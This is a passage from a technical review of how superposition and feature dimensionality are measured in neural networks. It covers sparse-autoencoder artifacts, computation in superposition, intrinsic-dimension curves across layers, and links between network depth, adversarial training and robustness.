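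The alternative capacity that Scherlis and colleagues proposed avoids this problem because it stretches the layer's space in a way that cancels the effect of M. It would give both features a full dimension before and after. It doesn't help with the triangle, where it gives every feature 2/3 regardless of which readout the next layer uses.

### Which networks allow the change

Elhage and colleagues describe this freedom for word embeddings. If a linear transformation M is applied to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, the model's outputs stay the same. The same is true of any linear bottleneck, which is a narrow layer with no nonlinear function between the matrix that writes to it and the one that reads from it, provided the two matrices can vary separately.

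They also count the residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, among the spaces whose axes have no special role. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. To transform it, one would multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by M and every matrix that reads from it by M⁻¹. This preserves the network's output exactly only if nothing else acts on the stream. Most transformers rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer reads it, and a shear changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. Rotations are then more or less the only changes that preserve the output, and they don't affect dimensionality. The second counterexample therefore applies less strongly to an ordinary language model than to a plain linear bottleneck.

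Elementwise nonlinearities, such as a ReLU on each neuron, restrict the freedom in another way. Rotating the layer before the nonlinearity mixes the neurons, and undoing the rotation afterwards doesn't generally restore the original outputs. The forum post *Some additional SAE thoughts* illustrates this by spreading a feature from one neuron across 100. Each neuron then received a tenth of the original signal. Its response was nearly linear over that smaller range, so the combined response was too. The signal had to be ten times as large to recover the original curve.

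Even with a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues note, one can multiply all of a hidden neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the model's outputs. They dealt with this by rescaling each neuron so that its largest incoming weight was 1. The choice of scale affects dimensionality. Suppose two features have incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two neurons. The vectors are perpendicular, so D = 1 for both. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights keeps every output the same, but the vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their squared cosine is 0.36, so D falls to 0.74. To compare D_i between ReLU networks, one has to fix the scale of every neuron first.

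Training also makes some of these equivalent networks much more likely than others. Weight decay, a common training method, penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the example with M, this sum over the two matrices is 4 before the change and 7.56 after it, so weight decay favours the perpendicular vectors. For two linear layers in a row, choosing the pair of matrices with the smallest sum for a given product fixes the first matrix up to a rotation, and so fixes the dimensionalities. If the product is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, as WᵀW is, the second matrix in that pair is the transpose of the first. Strong weight decay can therefore produce something like tied weights in a network that was not designed to have them.

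This makes the geometry depend on the input–output relation, but one still can't infer the relation from the geometry. For example, swapping two class labels at a classifier's output changes which inputs get which answer but leaves all the earlier feature vectors unchanged.

### An exchange about the measure

In an online discussion of the toy-model study, a critic objected that features per dimension depends on the scale of the weights, which can change in an ordinary ReLU network without affecting the classification. A defender replied that the toy model's tied weights prevent this rescaling, and that D_i is unaffected by scale and broadly agrees with the coarser features-per-dimension measure. The critic conceded not having considered the tied weights, and the defender agreed that features per dimension doesn't generalise to other models and tasks.

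Both were right about features per dimension. The point about D_i holds when the whole layer is rescaled together, but fails when neurons are rescaled separately, as the ReLU example shows. D_i is the better candidate for use elsewhere, but the problem still affects it.

The critic also suggested that the number of learned features could be a confounder, because learning more features might both give an attacker more to use and produce superposition as a side effect. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation in the toy model, where each output should depend on one feature. Storing additional features at right angles doesn't lengthen any row of G, so it gives the attacker no new way to move an output. In an image classifier, a class score properly depends on many features, and the example with 16 perpendicular features shows that their number alone can then make the score vulnerable.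 The objection is therefore stronger against later work that extends the argument to image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, and Stevinson and colleagues argue that interference explains why particular attacks succeed.

### Deep, thin networks

The critic's main objection concerned the shape of networks. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition makes networks vulnerable, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of parameters. According to the critic, a 2022 study found the opposite.

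The defender did not see why the superposition account would predict this, because two networks that learn the same features with the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shapes. The critic answered that it depends on whether superposition is a property of a layer or of a network. If a layer has to represent a given amount of information about an example, a layer with fewer neurons must represent more of it per neuron.

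They were making different assumptions about what each layer has to carry. Take two networks with 40,000 weights each that both use 200 features:

| | 4 layers of 100 neurons | 16 layers of 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at width² per layer | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Neurons in total | 400 | 800 |
| Features per neuron if every layer carries all 200 | 2 | 4 |
| Features per neuron if the layers divide the 200 equally | 0.5 | 0.25 |

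The deep network is twice as crowded under the critic's assumption, but half as crowded if each feature appears in only one layer. In the second case it is less crowded because narrow layers allow more neurons for the same number of weights. Real networks presumably fall in between, since later layers keep some features and replace others. We therefore can't draw a prediction from the objection without knowing how features persist across layers.

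*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 image classifiers, each with three stages of processing blocks. Varying depth alone or width alone showed no substantial correlation with robustness. When the study traded width for depth at a fixed amount of computation per image, robustness rose until the depth share reached about 0.7 and then fell rapidly. This share is the number of blocks divided by the sum of that number and the three stages' widening factors. The widening factors are multiples of a base width, so 0.7 is not a ratio of layers to neurons. For about five billion operations per image, the study's rule gives 35 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. A standard network of similar computational cost has 12 blocks and a widening factor of 10 in every stage.

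This supports the critic's main empirical claim, but the comparison differs from the one the objection calls for. The researchers matched the networks by computation rather than by parameters or performance, and they didn't measure superposition. The advantage also reversed in the thinnest networks.

Later studies report results in the same direction. *RobArch* (2023) held the number of parameters fixed, which is closer to the critic's terms. It changed the number of blocks in the four stages of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1, and narrowed the layers to compensate. Accuracy rose by 1.15 percentage points on clean images and by 2.03 to 2.75 points under attack, with the largest gain against the largest perturbations. Taking this change further led to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure of adversarial training that removes much of the robustness.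 *Robust Principles* (2023) reports that robust networks on ImageNet, a large image collection, have a lower ratio of width to depth than ResNet-50.

The position of the narrow layers also matters. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, a separate group (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adversarially trained 125 versions of a three-stage network with different numbers of blocks in each stage. The five most robust versions all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and the best used about half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage from a widening factor of 10 to 4 also improved robustness, but narrowing it further to 2 made the network less robust than at 4. Narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness.

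The early-stage result fits the idea that crowding does harm. The last-stage result may not count against it, because these networks sorted images into only ten classes and even the narrowed last stage had far more than ten channels. That left plenty of room for the class directions, though the stage may still have crowded other features.

The 2021 study explains its results using the Lipschitz constant rather than superposition. This constant is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. For a network with random Gaussian weights, the study proves an upper bound on the expected constant that multiplies together one factor per layer, (√h_{j−1} + √h_j)σ_j, where h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j is the standard deviation of its weights. The bound grows with width, which is consistent with the benefit of a smaller last stage. But it also grows exponentially with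 depth, so it doesn't explain why deeper networks did better with the same resources. If σ_j shrinks as one over the square root of the width, as it does under common initialisation schemes, the width cancels out for layers of equal size and the bound grows only with depth.

All four studies used adversarially trained networks, so they provide limited evidence about superposition in ordinary ones. Adversarial training reduced superposition in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, although eliminating it took attacks as large as 80 per cent of the input's length. If the same happens in image classifiers, these networks may have less of the interference that the objection concerns. Depth could also help for other reasons, such as making it easier to fit the altered training images. A direct test would be to train deep and shallow networks without adversarial training, match them for accuracy and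 parameter count, and measure both their robustness and the features each layer carries.

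## How features are recombined between layers

A network can carry a feature unchanged from one layer to the next, add several features together, combine them nonlinearly into a new one, or build a single feature over several layers. These operations have different effects on a dimensionality measure taken at one layer, and sometimes the result depends more on the analyst's list of features than on the network.

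### Features carried forward

Each transformer layer adds vectors to the residual stream, where they stay until a later layer cancels them. Measuring each layer separately therefore counts the same feature many times. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example with five layers. Two features are present in all five layers, and the network combines them into a third that is present in the last three. A separate SAE for each layer would find 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 features in total, although the network has three.

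Averaging over layers, as Bereska and colleagues did, avoids the inflated total but doesn't show which features the layers share. If two layers each have 100 effective features, the average is 100 whether they share all of them or none.

Dimensionality can fail to track a feature across layers even when the feature's vector stays the same. Suppose "fur" has a dimension to itself in the fourth layer, and the fifth layer leaves its vector unchanged but writes a new feature that points in the opposite direction. Fur's dimensionality falls from 1 to ½ because it now shares its dimension with the new feature.

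In real networks, feature vectors also seem to change direction between layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a single sparse dictionary shared by several layers, on all the layers of an 18-layer model. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it activates on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but drifted substantially even where the features remained strong.

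The researchers also compared the stream before a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that applies a nonlinear function at each position in the text, with the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. Features present in both had only weakly similar directions in the two places. The researchers suggest that MLPs pass on many features without changing them nonlinearly, but along a different axis. Rotating all the features together would leave every D_i unchanged, but if each feature changes direction separately, the angles between them change, and so do the dimensionalities. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

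### Added features, and composition

Suppose a layer adds the features "fur", "ears" and "snout" with equal weight along one dimension to form "dog". Each of the three original features has a third of that dimension, but if the analyst lists "dog" in their place, "dog" has all of it.

The question of whether a combination of features is itself a feature also arises within a single layer. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network represents something by activating several independent features at once. He borrows examples of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, say, a local code has one neuron for each of the 16 combinations. A compositional code has eight neurons, one per colour and one per shape, and activates two at a time. A dense code gives each combination its own pattern across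 four neurons.

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns. Four on-or-off neurons have 16 possible patterns. If four features can occur in any combination, they use all 16 and leave none for a fifth. If only one thing occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 16 things, though a later layer needs a nonlinear function to read them. Sparse features fall in between, because combinations that rarely occur leave patterns free for other features.

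Composition can look like superposition when dimensionality is measured at only one layer. In the eight-neuron code, each colour and each shape has a dimensionality of 1. If an analyst instead treats the 16 coloured shapes as the features, the vector for "red square" is the sum of the vectors for "red" and "square". It has a cosine of ½ with the six other combinations that share its colour or shape, and is perpendicular to the other nine, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 6 × ¼) = 0.4. If the combinations are equally common, a dictionary of colours and shapes gives F = 8 effective features and ψ = 1, while a dictionary of coloured shapes gives F = 16 and ψ = 2.

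An SAE may well learn the longer list, with entries for combinations such as "red square". If its dictionary vectors have length 1, it can reconstruct a red square perfectly by activating "red" and "square" at strength 1 each, for a total of 2, or by activating a single "red square" entry at strength 1.41. A penalty on total activation is therefore lower for the single entry.

Probes can mislead in the opposite direction. Olah points out that a linear probe can detect "red" in the local code by adding up the neurons for red things, but he doesn't think we should say that code has a "red" feature.

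Adding perpendicular features can also lose information. In the compositional code, a red circle with a blue square produces the same activations as a blue circle with a red square. Every feature has D = 1 and a probe can read them all, but the activations don't show which colour belongs to which shape. To keep this information, the network must store it some other way. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses mechanisms that use "ID" vectors, which may link features by reference instead of carrying a value. An analyst who looks only for directions with a recognisable meaning could overlook such a vector, and omitting it also changes the computed dimensionality of any feature that overlaps with it.

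### A new feature from two old ones

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One layer stores them at right angles, so each has D = 1. The next layer has a single neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is the logical AND of the two bits, 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

To calculate the dimensionality of x₁ and x₂ in the new layer, an analyst needs a vector for each in that layer. The obvious way to get these vectors is to fit the neuron's activation as a linear function of the two bits. The best fit is ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼. Both vectors have length ½ and lie along the same dimension, so D = ¼/(¼ + ¼) = ½ for each. If the analyst instead describes the layer by the new feature, AND, there is only one vector and its dimensionality is 1. If the analyst includes all three features, the fit puts all the weight on AND, so AND has D = 1 and x₁ and x₂ have D = 0.

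In each case the values add up to 1 because the layer has only one dimension, and the choice of feature list determines how that dimension is divided. Both of the shorter lists are valid. Listing the old features allows a comparison with the previous layer, though they explain only two thirds of the neuron's variance. AND explains all of the variance but has no earlier dimensionality to compare with.

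*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by giving each layer its own list of the features it outputs. A layer computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. The AND neuron does not meet this definition, since it is one neuron with one output. The definition is clear if one already knows what the layer computes, but an analyst of a trained network is usually trying to find that out.

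The value of ½ also gives little information about how the old features affect the new one. The table compares four things the new dimension could hold, given the same two fair bits.

| New dimension | Best linear fit | Variance explained | D of x₁ and x₂ | Effect of switching x₁ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ | 100% | ½ each | Always +1 |
| AND | ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼ | 67% | ½ each | +1 if x₂ is on, otherwise 0 |
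| OR | ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ¼ | 67% | ½ each | +1 if x₂ is off, otherwise 0 |
| XOR (one but not both) | ½ | 0% | 0 each | +1 if x₂ is off, −1 if it is on |

The sum, AND and OR of two bits give the same dimensionality, although they relate inputs to outputs differently. For XOR, the linear fit gives both bits a zero vector, so D = 0 by convention, even though the output depends entirely on them.

The fit gets worse when features are sparse, as they usually are in superposition. If each bit is on with probability p, the linear fit explains a share 2p/(1 + p) of the variance in AND. For p = 0.01 this is about 2 per cent, but D is still ½ for each bit. When the probabilities differ, so do the dimensionalities. If x₁ is on half the time and x₂ a tenth of the time, the fitted weights are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which gives dimensionalities of about 0.04 and 0.96. The neuron's output is symmetric in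 the two bits, so this difference comes only from how often each bit is on in the data.

### Computing with features in superposition

A neuron that computes a single AND reads only the inputs to that AND. A layer that has to compute many ANDs may share neurons among them, and theorists have tried to work out the limits of this sharing.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a layer that computes the AND of every pair of on-or-off features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it an offset of −1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features. Other active features change some of these outputs,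 but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are on at once.

The required width grows only as a power of log m when each feature arrives on its own neuron, but roughly as √m when the features arrive in superposition. These rates apply to very large m. Shi and colleagues point out that one of the logarithmic factors, log₂⁸ m, is about 25 billion for a million features.

Dimensionality is a poor measure of how well such a layer works. The features' dimensionalities still can't add up to more than the number of neurons, so if 10,000 neurons computed all 499,500 ANDs, the average could not exceed 0.02. Yet a linear readout could recover every AND to within the permitted error. The small average shows that the features share neurons, but not that the sharing does harm.

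Hänni and colleagues also show that a feature can be readable at one layer without the next layer being able to use it. Two features can each be linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides the inputs with the feature from those without it, but the gap at the boundary may be so small that no MLP layer can make their AND linearly separable. This can happen even when the readout vectors are perpendicular. Features combine reliably if a linear readout gives each one's value with a small enough error on every input. This condition depends on the readout and on which inputs occur, and D_i includes neither.

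A feature may also be readable even if the network never uses it. The same researchers prove that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, every pairwise AND can be read by some linear map. They suggest this could explain why probes have found arbitrary XORs of concepts in language models. If a one-layer measure takes its list of features from successful probes, the list may therefore include combinations that no later layer uses.

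Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, set a limit on computation that doesn't apply to storage. A layer can store m′ sparse features in a number of dimensions that grows as log m′. To compute m′ features for the families of tasks they study, a network needs a number of neurons that grows at least as √(m′ log m′). Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 neurons could therefore compute at most about a million features, far fewer than they could store. The limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any task in the family by changing only its parameters. As Shi and colleagues note, a network specialised for one task may need fewer neurons, which is why the all-pairs construction can be narrower.

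Adler and Shavit found that the right method depends on a feature's "influence", the number of output features it affects. Their construction sends inputs that affect few outputs to dedicated channels, which may themselves be in superposition, and treats high-influence inputs differently. A feature's dimensionality in the layer where it arrives does not depend on how many outputs the next layer uses it for.

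The two groups' constructions for deep networks also differ in capacity. With d neurons per layer, Hänni and colleagues can imitate circuits of width about d^1.5, while Adler and Shavit get close to d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to the interface between layers, since Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues don't think the readout's exactness alone can explain the difference, because a linear readout with an error below ½ also becomes exact after thresholding, and the constructions solve different tasks. Either way, the number of features a layer can usefully hold depends partly on what the next layer does to them.

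### Do trained networks compute this way?

A construction proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) distinguishes two difficulties a trained network may face: its input features may already be in superposition, or it may have too few neurons to compute the new features separately. Dimensionality measured on a layer's input concerns only the first difficulty.

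Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about whether a network computed more features than it had neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, and they took this as evidence that it computed more than 50 features. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the network's fixed embedding and residual connection had mixed the features linearly into the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

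*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the mixing and changed the training objective. With squared error, the network learned only half of the 100 features. With the fourth power, which punishes large mistakes more, it learned all of them about equally well. The best baseline without superposition had a loss about 26 times higher. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When the experimenters moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output moved to that other feature in every pair they tested.

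Here a one-layer measure would detect a real change in computation. In the squared-error network, if each learned feature has its own neuron, 50 features have a whole dimension each and 50 have none. In the fourth-power network, all 100 features share 50 dimensions, so they average at most half a dimension each. The evidence that the shared neurons do the computing comes from the intervention, because a layer that only stores the features could produce the same dimensionality values.

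*The Ball and the Box* (2026) concludes that "a dimension count alone does not identify computation in superposition", because several mechanisms can work with far fewer neurons than features. It also warns against relying on average accuracy, since a layer that computes many logic gates at once can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs.

### Features spread over several layers

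Lindsey and colleagues give a reason to expect some features to be split across layers. Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers work almost in parallel. If the model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can divide one step between two layers. They call this cross-layer superposition.

Suppose, for example, that the MLP in layer 5 writes a + b along one direction, and the MLP in layer 6 writes a − b along a perpendicular direction. Within each MLP's output, the features a and b share one dimension, so each has D = ½. When the two outputs are added, the vectors for a and b are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so each feature has D = 1. A later layer that reads both directions can recover a and b exactly, even though they are indistinguishable in the layer 5 MLP's output.

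Counting effective features doesn't solve the problem. If a and b are equally common, always positive and never active together, an ideal SAE finds one feature in layer 5's output and two in layer 6's. The analyst might conclude that layer 6 had split a feature, when each layer had contributed part of the same representation. Measuring the residual stream after layer 6 would give the right answer here, because it contains both layers' contributions.

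Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss features that a network distributes across layers through residual connections or attention, which moves information between positions in a text. They propose extending the measure across depth, but say this would require new kinds of SAE. The limitation affects their finding that adversarial training raises the feature count in some layers and lowers it in others, because part of that pattern could come from computation shifting between layers.

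It's unclear how common such features are. Lindsey and colleagues found many crosscoder features with substantial strength across most or all layers, which fits the idea. But they note that a network could also form a feature in one layer and amplify it in later ones. This would be a carried feature, although amplifying it would raise its dimensionality if the vectors it overlaps with stayed the same.

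Later work casts more doubt on the strength measurements. *fmxcoders* reports that the entries of standard crosscoders look spread across layers when judged by the lengths of their vectors in each layer, but that on average only one or two layers effectively drive each entry's activation. The paper still accepts that many features span several layers, and concludes that standard crosscoders largely fail to recover them.

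There is also no established number to replace the one-layer measures. Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for features distributed over layers. In the example of a and b, placing the two outputs side by side was enough because each added a new direction. But in a residual stream, most of what one layer contains is also in the next, so adding up every layer's dimensions would count the same capacity repeatedly.

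### A separate code for combinations?

These accounts all treat a combination as another feature or a sum of existing ones. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks use two codes in the same activation space, one to represent which features are present and another to represent how they combine. In the paper's example, "surprise" with "birthday" produces joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" produces anxiety.

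Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 entries on the middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. A second model used the SAE's active entries to predict what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It combined a linear part with a nonlinear part built from products of pairs of entries, and reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4 per cent. The linear part accounted for 95.5 per cent of this correction and the nonlinear part for 4.5 per cent. Claflin also set one combination feature to different values and found that its effect on formal and emotional words was not simply additive (p = 0.027).

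These results only weakly support a separate code. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of the combinations that the linear part captures. The nonlinear part also has a simpler explanation, which is that the list of features is incomplete. In the AND example, the linear fit left a third of the variance unexplained, and the missing term is the product (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½). Either a model with products or adding AND to the list of features would recover that term, so better reconstruction isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. The experiments also covered only one layer of one model, and the intervention used a feature that Claflin had chosen from 7,500 because it responded strongly to the test sentences. Still, Claflin identifies a real gap in measures that assume features only add.

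### When only the dictionary changes

An SAE can make features look recombined when the network has only carried them forward. One cause is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one feature into several narrower entries. Suppose the SAE for layer 4 has an entry for "French text", and a larger SAE for layer 5 has entries for "French recipes" and "French news". Layer 5 then appears to have combined language with topic. If the layer 4 SAE is instead the larger one and has the two narrower entries, layer 5 appears to have added two specific features to form a general one.

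Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case of splitting, in which an SAE trained to reconstruct one layer's activations had 593 dictionary entries clustered around a single high-variance direction. Another SAE, also trained to preserve the network's output, had two. Replacing the activations along that direction at tokens after the first barely changed the output. A one-layer measure based on the first SAE would therefore give a lot of weight to a direction the network hardly used.

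Bereska and colleagues suggest that dictionary entries that always activate together probably belong to one feature, and that one could count only entries that sometimes activate separately. This would exclude some spurious entries, but not "French recipes" and "French news", which would seldom activate together.

Absorption is a different error, in which an entry for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that have the feature because a more specific entry already represents it there. Suppose a layer stores "animal" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a dog produces the activation (1, 1). The SAE could activate both entries at strength 1, for a total of 2, but it can lower its penalty by learning a single entry along (1, 1) and activating it at 1.41. The "animal" entry then activates only for animals other than dogs. The two dictionary vectors are 45 degrees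 apart, and each has a dimensionality of 2/3 instead of 1.

If the SAE for the next layer avoids absorption and has an ordinary "animal" entry, an analyst comparing the two layers would find that both "dog" and "animals other than dogs" activate it. This looks like an OR, although the network has computed nothing new. In one benchmark that Shi and colleagues cite, absorption grew worse with larger dictionaries for every SAE design except the Matryoshka SAE, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one to reconstruct the activations on their own. Bereska and colleagues used the same weights for encoding and decoding, which they say can also prevent absorption. Using identical SAE settings at every layer helps only partly, because features may be more correlated or more crowded in one layer than in another.

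Interference can look like recombination even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose "fur" and "carpet" have unit vectors with a cosine of 0.3, and the next layer forms "dog" by reading along the fur vector. The weight from fur to dog is then 1, and the weight from carpet to dog is 0.3. An analyst might take the 0.3 weight for a learned connection. An active carpet feature does raise the dog score unless a threshold removes the effect, but the network may have no use for it.

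In a 2025 report summarised by Shi and colleagues, Olah and colleagues tried to separate such accidental weights from the others by size. For one feature in a one-layer language model, the sizes overlapped, so no cut-off could separate the two kinds. A toy model reproduced the overlap. The researchers labelled their report low-confidence, but it implies that a large weight between two features may still be accidental.

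## What measurements at successive layers have found

The number of effective features and the intrinsic dimension both rise and fall with depth, and researchers have noticed that the two curves look alike. These curves do not show that one layer's value depends on another's. Adversarial training is a better test because it changes the whole network, so researchers can check whether the values at different layers change together.

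### Effective features in Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues counted effective features throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They used SAEs that another group had trained on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, which all have 512 dimensions. Each SAE had 32,768 dictionary entries. They ran 20,000 short passages of text through the model, enough for the counts to level off.

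The number of effective features was highest in the MLP outputs, followed by the residual stream and then the attention outputs. It rose to a peak at MLP 1, fell through the middle layers, then rose again and fell before the end.

The paper gives two values for the peak, which differ by a factor of about two. A figure caption puts it at 10,000 effective features, or 20 times the number of neurons, but the main text gives 5,600 for MLP 1, out of 21,000 dictionary entries that were ever active. With 512 dimensions, 10,000 is about 20 per dimension and 5,600 is about 11. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may come from different sample sizes or different versions of the analysis. Both values are far above one effective feature per dimension, so either one supports the conclusion that the layer is in superposition.

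A middle-layer MLP with fewer effective features makes a less varied contribution to the residual stream, but the stream can still contain what earlier layers wrote. The dip in the middle layers therefore does not necessarily mean that the stream itself represents fewer features there.

### Intrinsic dimension

Bereska and colleagues compare their curve with a "hunchback" shape known from studies of intrinsic dimension. Ansuini and colleagues found this shape in image classifiers in 2019, according to *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026). The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell towards the output, and networks with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer tended to do better on new images.

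These estimates come from distances between neighbouring points. In a d-dimensional cloud, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so when d is large, the second-nearest neighbour is only slightly farther away than the nearest. The simplest method divides the second distance by the first for each point, averages the logarithms of these ratios and takes the reciprocal of that average. An average logarithm of 0.1 gives an estimate of 10 dimensions, and 0.05 gives 20.

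Language models show a similar pattern. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) reports that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across layers on four datasets. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models from three families, with layer widths from 768 to 2,048. The estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six, or 1 to 3 per cent of the width.

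In Pythia-70M, by contrast, the number of effective features peaks at 11 or 20 times the width. The curves are similar only in shape, and only partly, because the effective-feature count rises a second time.

The estimates also depend on which points are compared. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found a peak in dimension that was much lower for random text and absent in untrained models. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that shuffling a prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the dimension. These results needn't conflict, because the first study compares many texts, using the model's state at the last token of each, while the second compares the tokens within one prompt.

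Osman and colleagues showed that the choice of word sample can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. In the language model Qwen3-8B, prepositions had a higher intrinsic dimension than nouns when both samples had 25 words with 400 examples each. Nouns had seemed to have the higher dimension at nearly every layer when the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43.

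The number of neighbours the estimator considers explains this result. Osman and colleagues' estimator compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the k/2-th. If a word has more than k examples in the sample, both neighbours are usually the same word in another context, and the estimate describes variation within a word. If it has k/2 examples or fewer, both neighbours must be other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary. In the first comparison, k was 128 and the noun and preposition samples each had 10,000 examples, or about 4 per noun and 230 per preposition. The estimator therefore mostly measured the vocabulary for nouns and variation within words for prepositions.

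In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a token's close neighbours were occurrences of the same word. By the last layers, that share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the most varied samples. At each setting of k, one sample's dimension estimate was among the lowest at first and among the highest by the end. Estimated dimension can therefore rise with depth partly because the estimator is measuring something different in later layers.

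### Why the true dimension cannot rise

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue that the rising part of these curves can't reflect an increase in intrinsic dimension. Nearly every layer type in common use has a finite Lipschitz constant L, so points within a distance r of a given point stay within Lr of that point's image. A ball of radius Lr in the new layer therefore holds at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r did in the old one, so the exponent d can't rise. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary allows only separate points.

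Since the estimates do rise, they must reflect something else. Schulte and Rügamer measured three language models on 10,000 prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. The estimates closely followed an entropy calculated from the eigenvalues of the activations, a measure of how widely the variance is spread over directions.

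Effective features are also calculated from an entropy, but over dictionary entries instead of directions. The two kinds of curve may therefore look alike because activity spreads out in the early layers and narrows later. This explanation is a guess, but calculating both entropies for the same model could test it.

### A similar curve, but the same features?

Each value on these curves comes from a single layer, so the curves can't show whether a feature persists from one layer to the next. Two of the intrinsic-dimension studies suggest that representations change considerably across layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, the representations at the peak in different models predicted each other, but they didn't predict the models' initial representations of the input or those in later layers.

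*The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) varied the number of worked examples in the prompts given to six models. Estimates of intrinsic dimension in the early layers were similar whatever the number, but they diverged from the middle of the network onwards. Late layers had a lower dimension when their grouping of the inputs agreed better with the letter given as the answer. Adding examples doesn't change a model's weights, so similar early values led to different late ones in the same network. The tracking claim requires that a later value can be worked out from an earlier one, and for intrinsic dimension, at least, the early value wasn't enough to do this.

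### Adversarial training in toy models

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy models with 100 equally important features, 20 hidden dimensions and varying sparsity. They then trained matching models partly on adversarially perturbed inputs, with each perturbation limited to a tenth of the input's length. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about half as large in the adversarially trained model. The general arrangement of the features stayed much the same.

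The robust models were often more robust than expected from their features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others, even when the overall amount of superposition is the same. That fits the definition of features per dimension, which does not depend on the angles between vectors.

Features per dimension can fall because a network stores fewer features or because it stores the same features with shorter vectors. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted the features in toy models of the same size, treating a feature as dropped if its vector was shorter than 0.01. At four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones.

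Elimadi then tested which features the models drop. For a new dataset, Elimadi multiplied the strengths of 30 features labelled "robust" by 6.0 and those of 70 labelled "non-robust" by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

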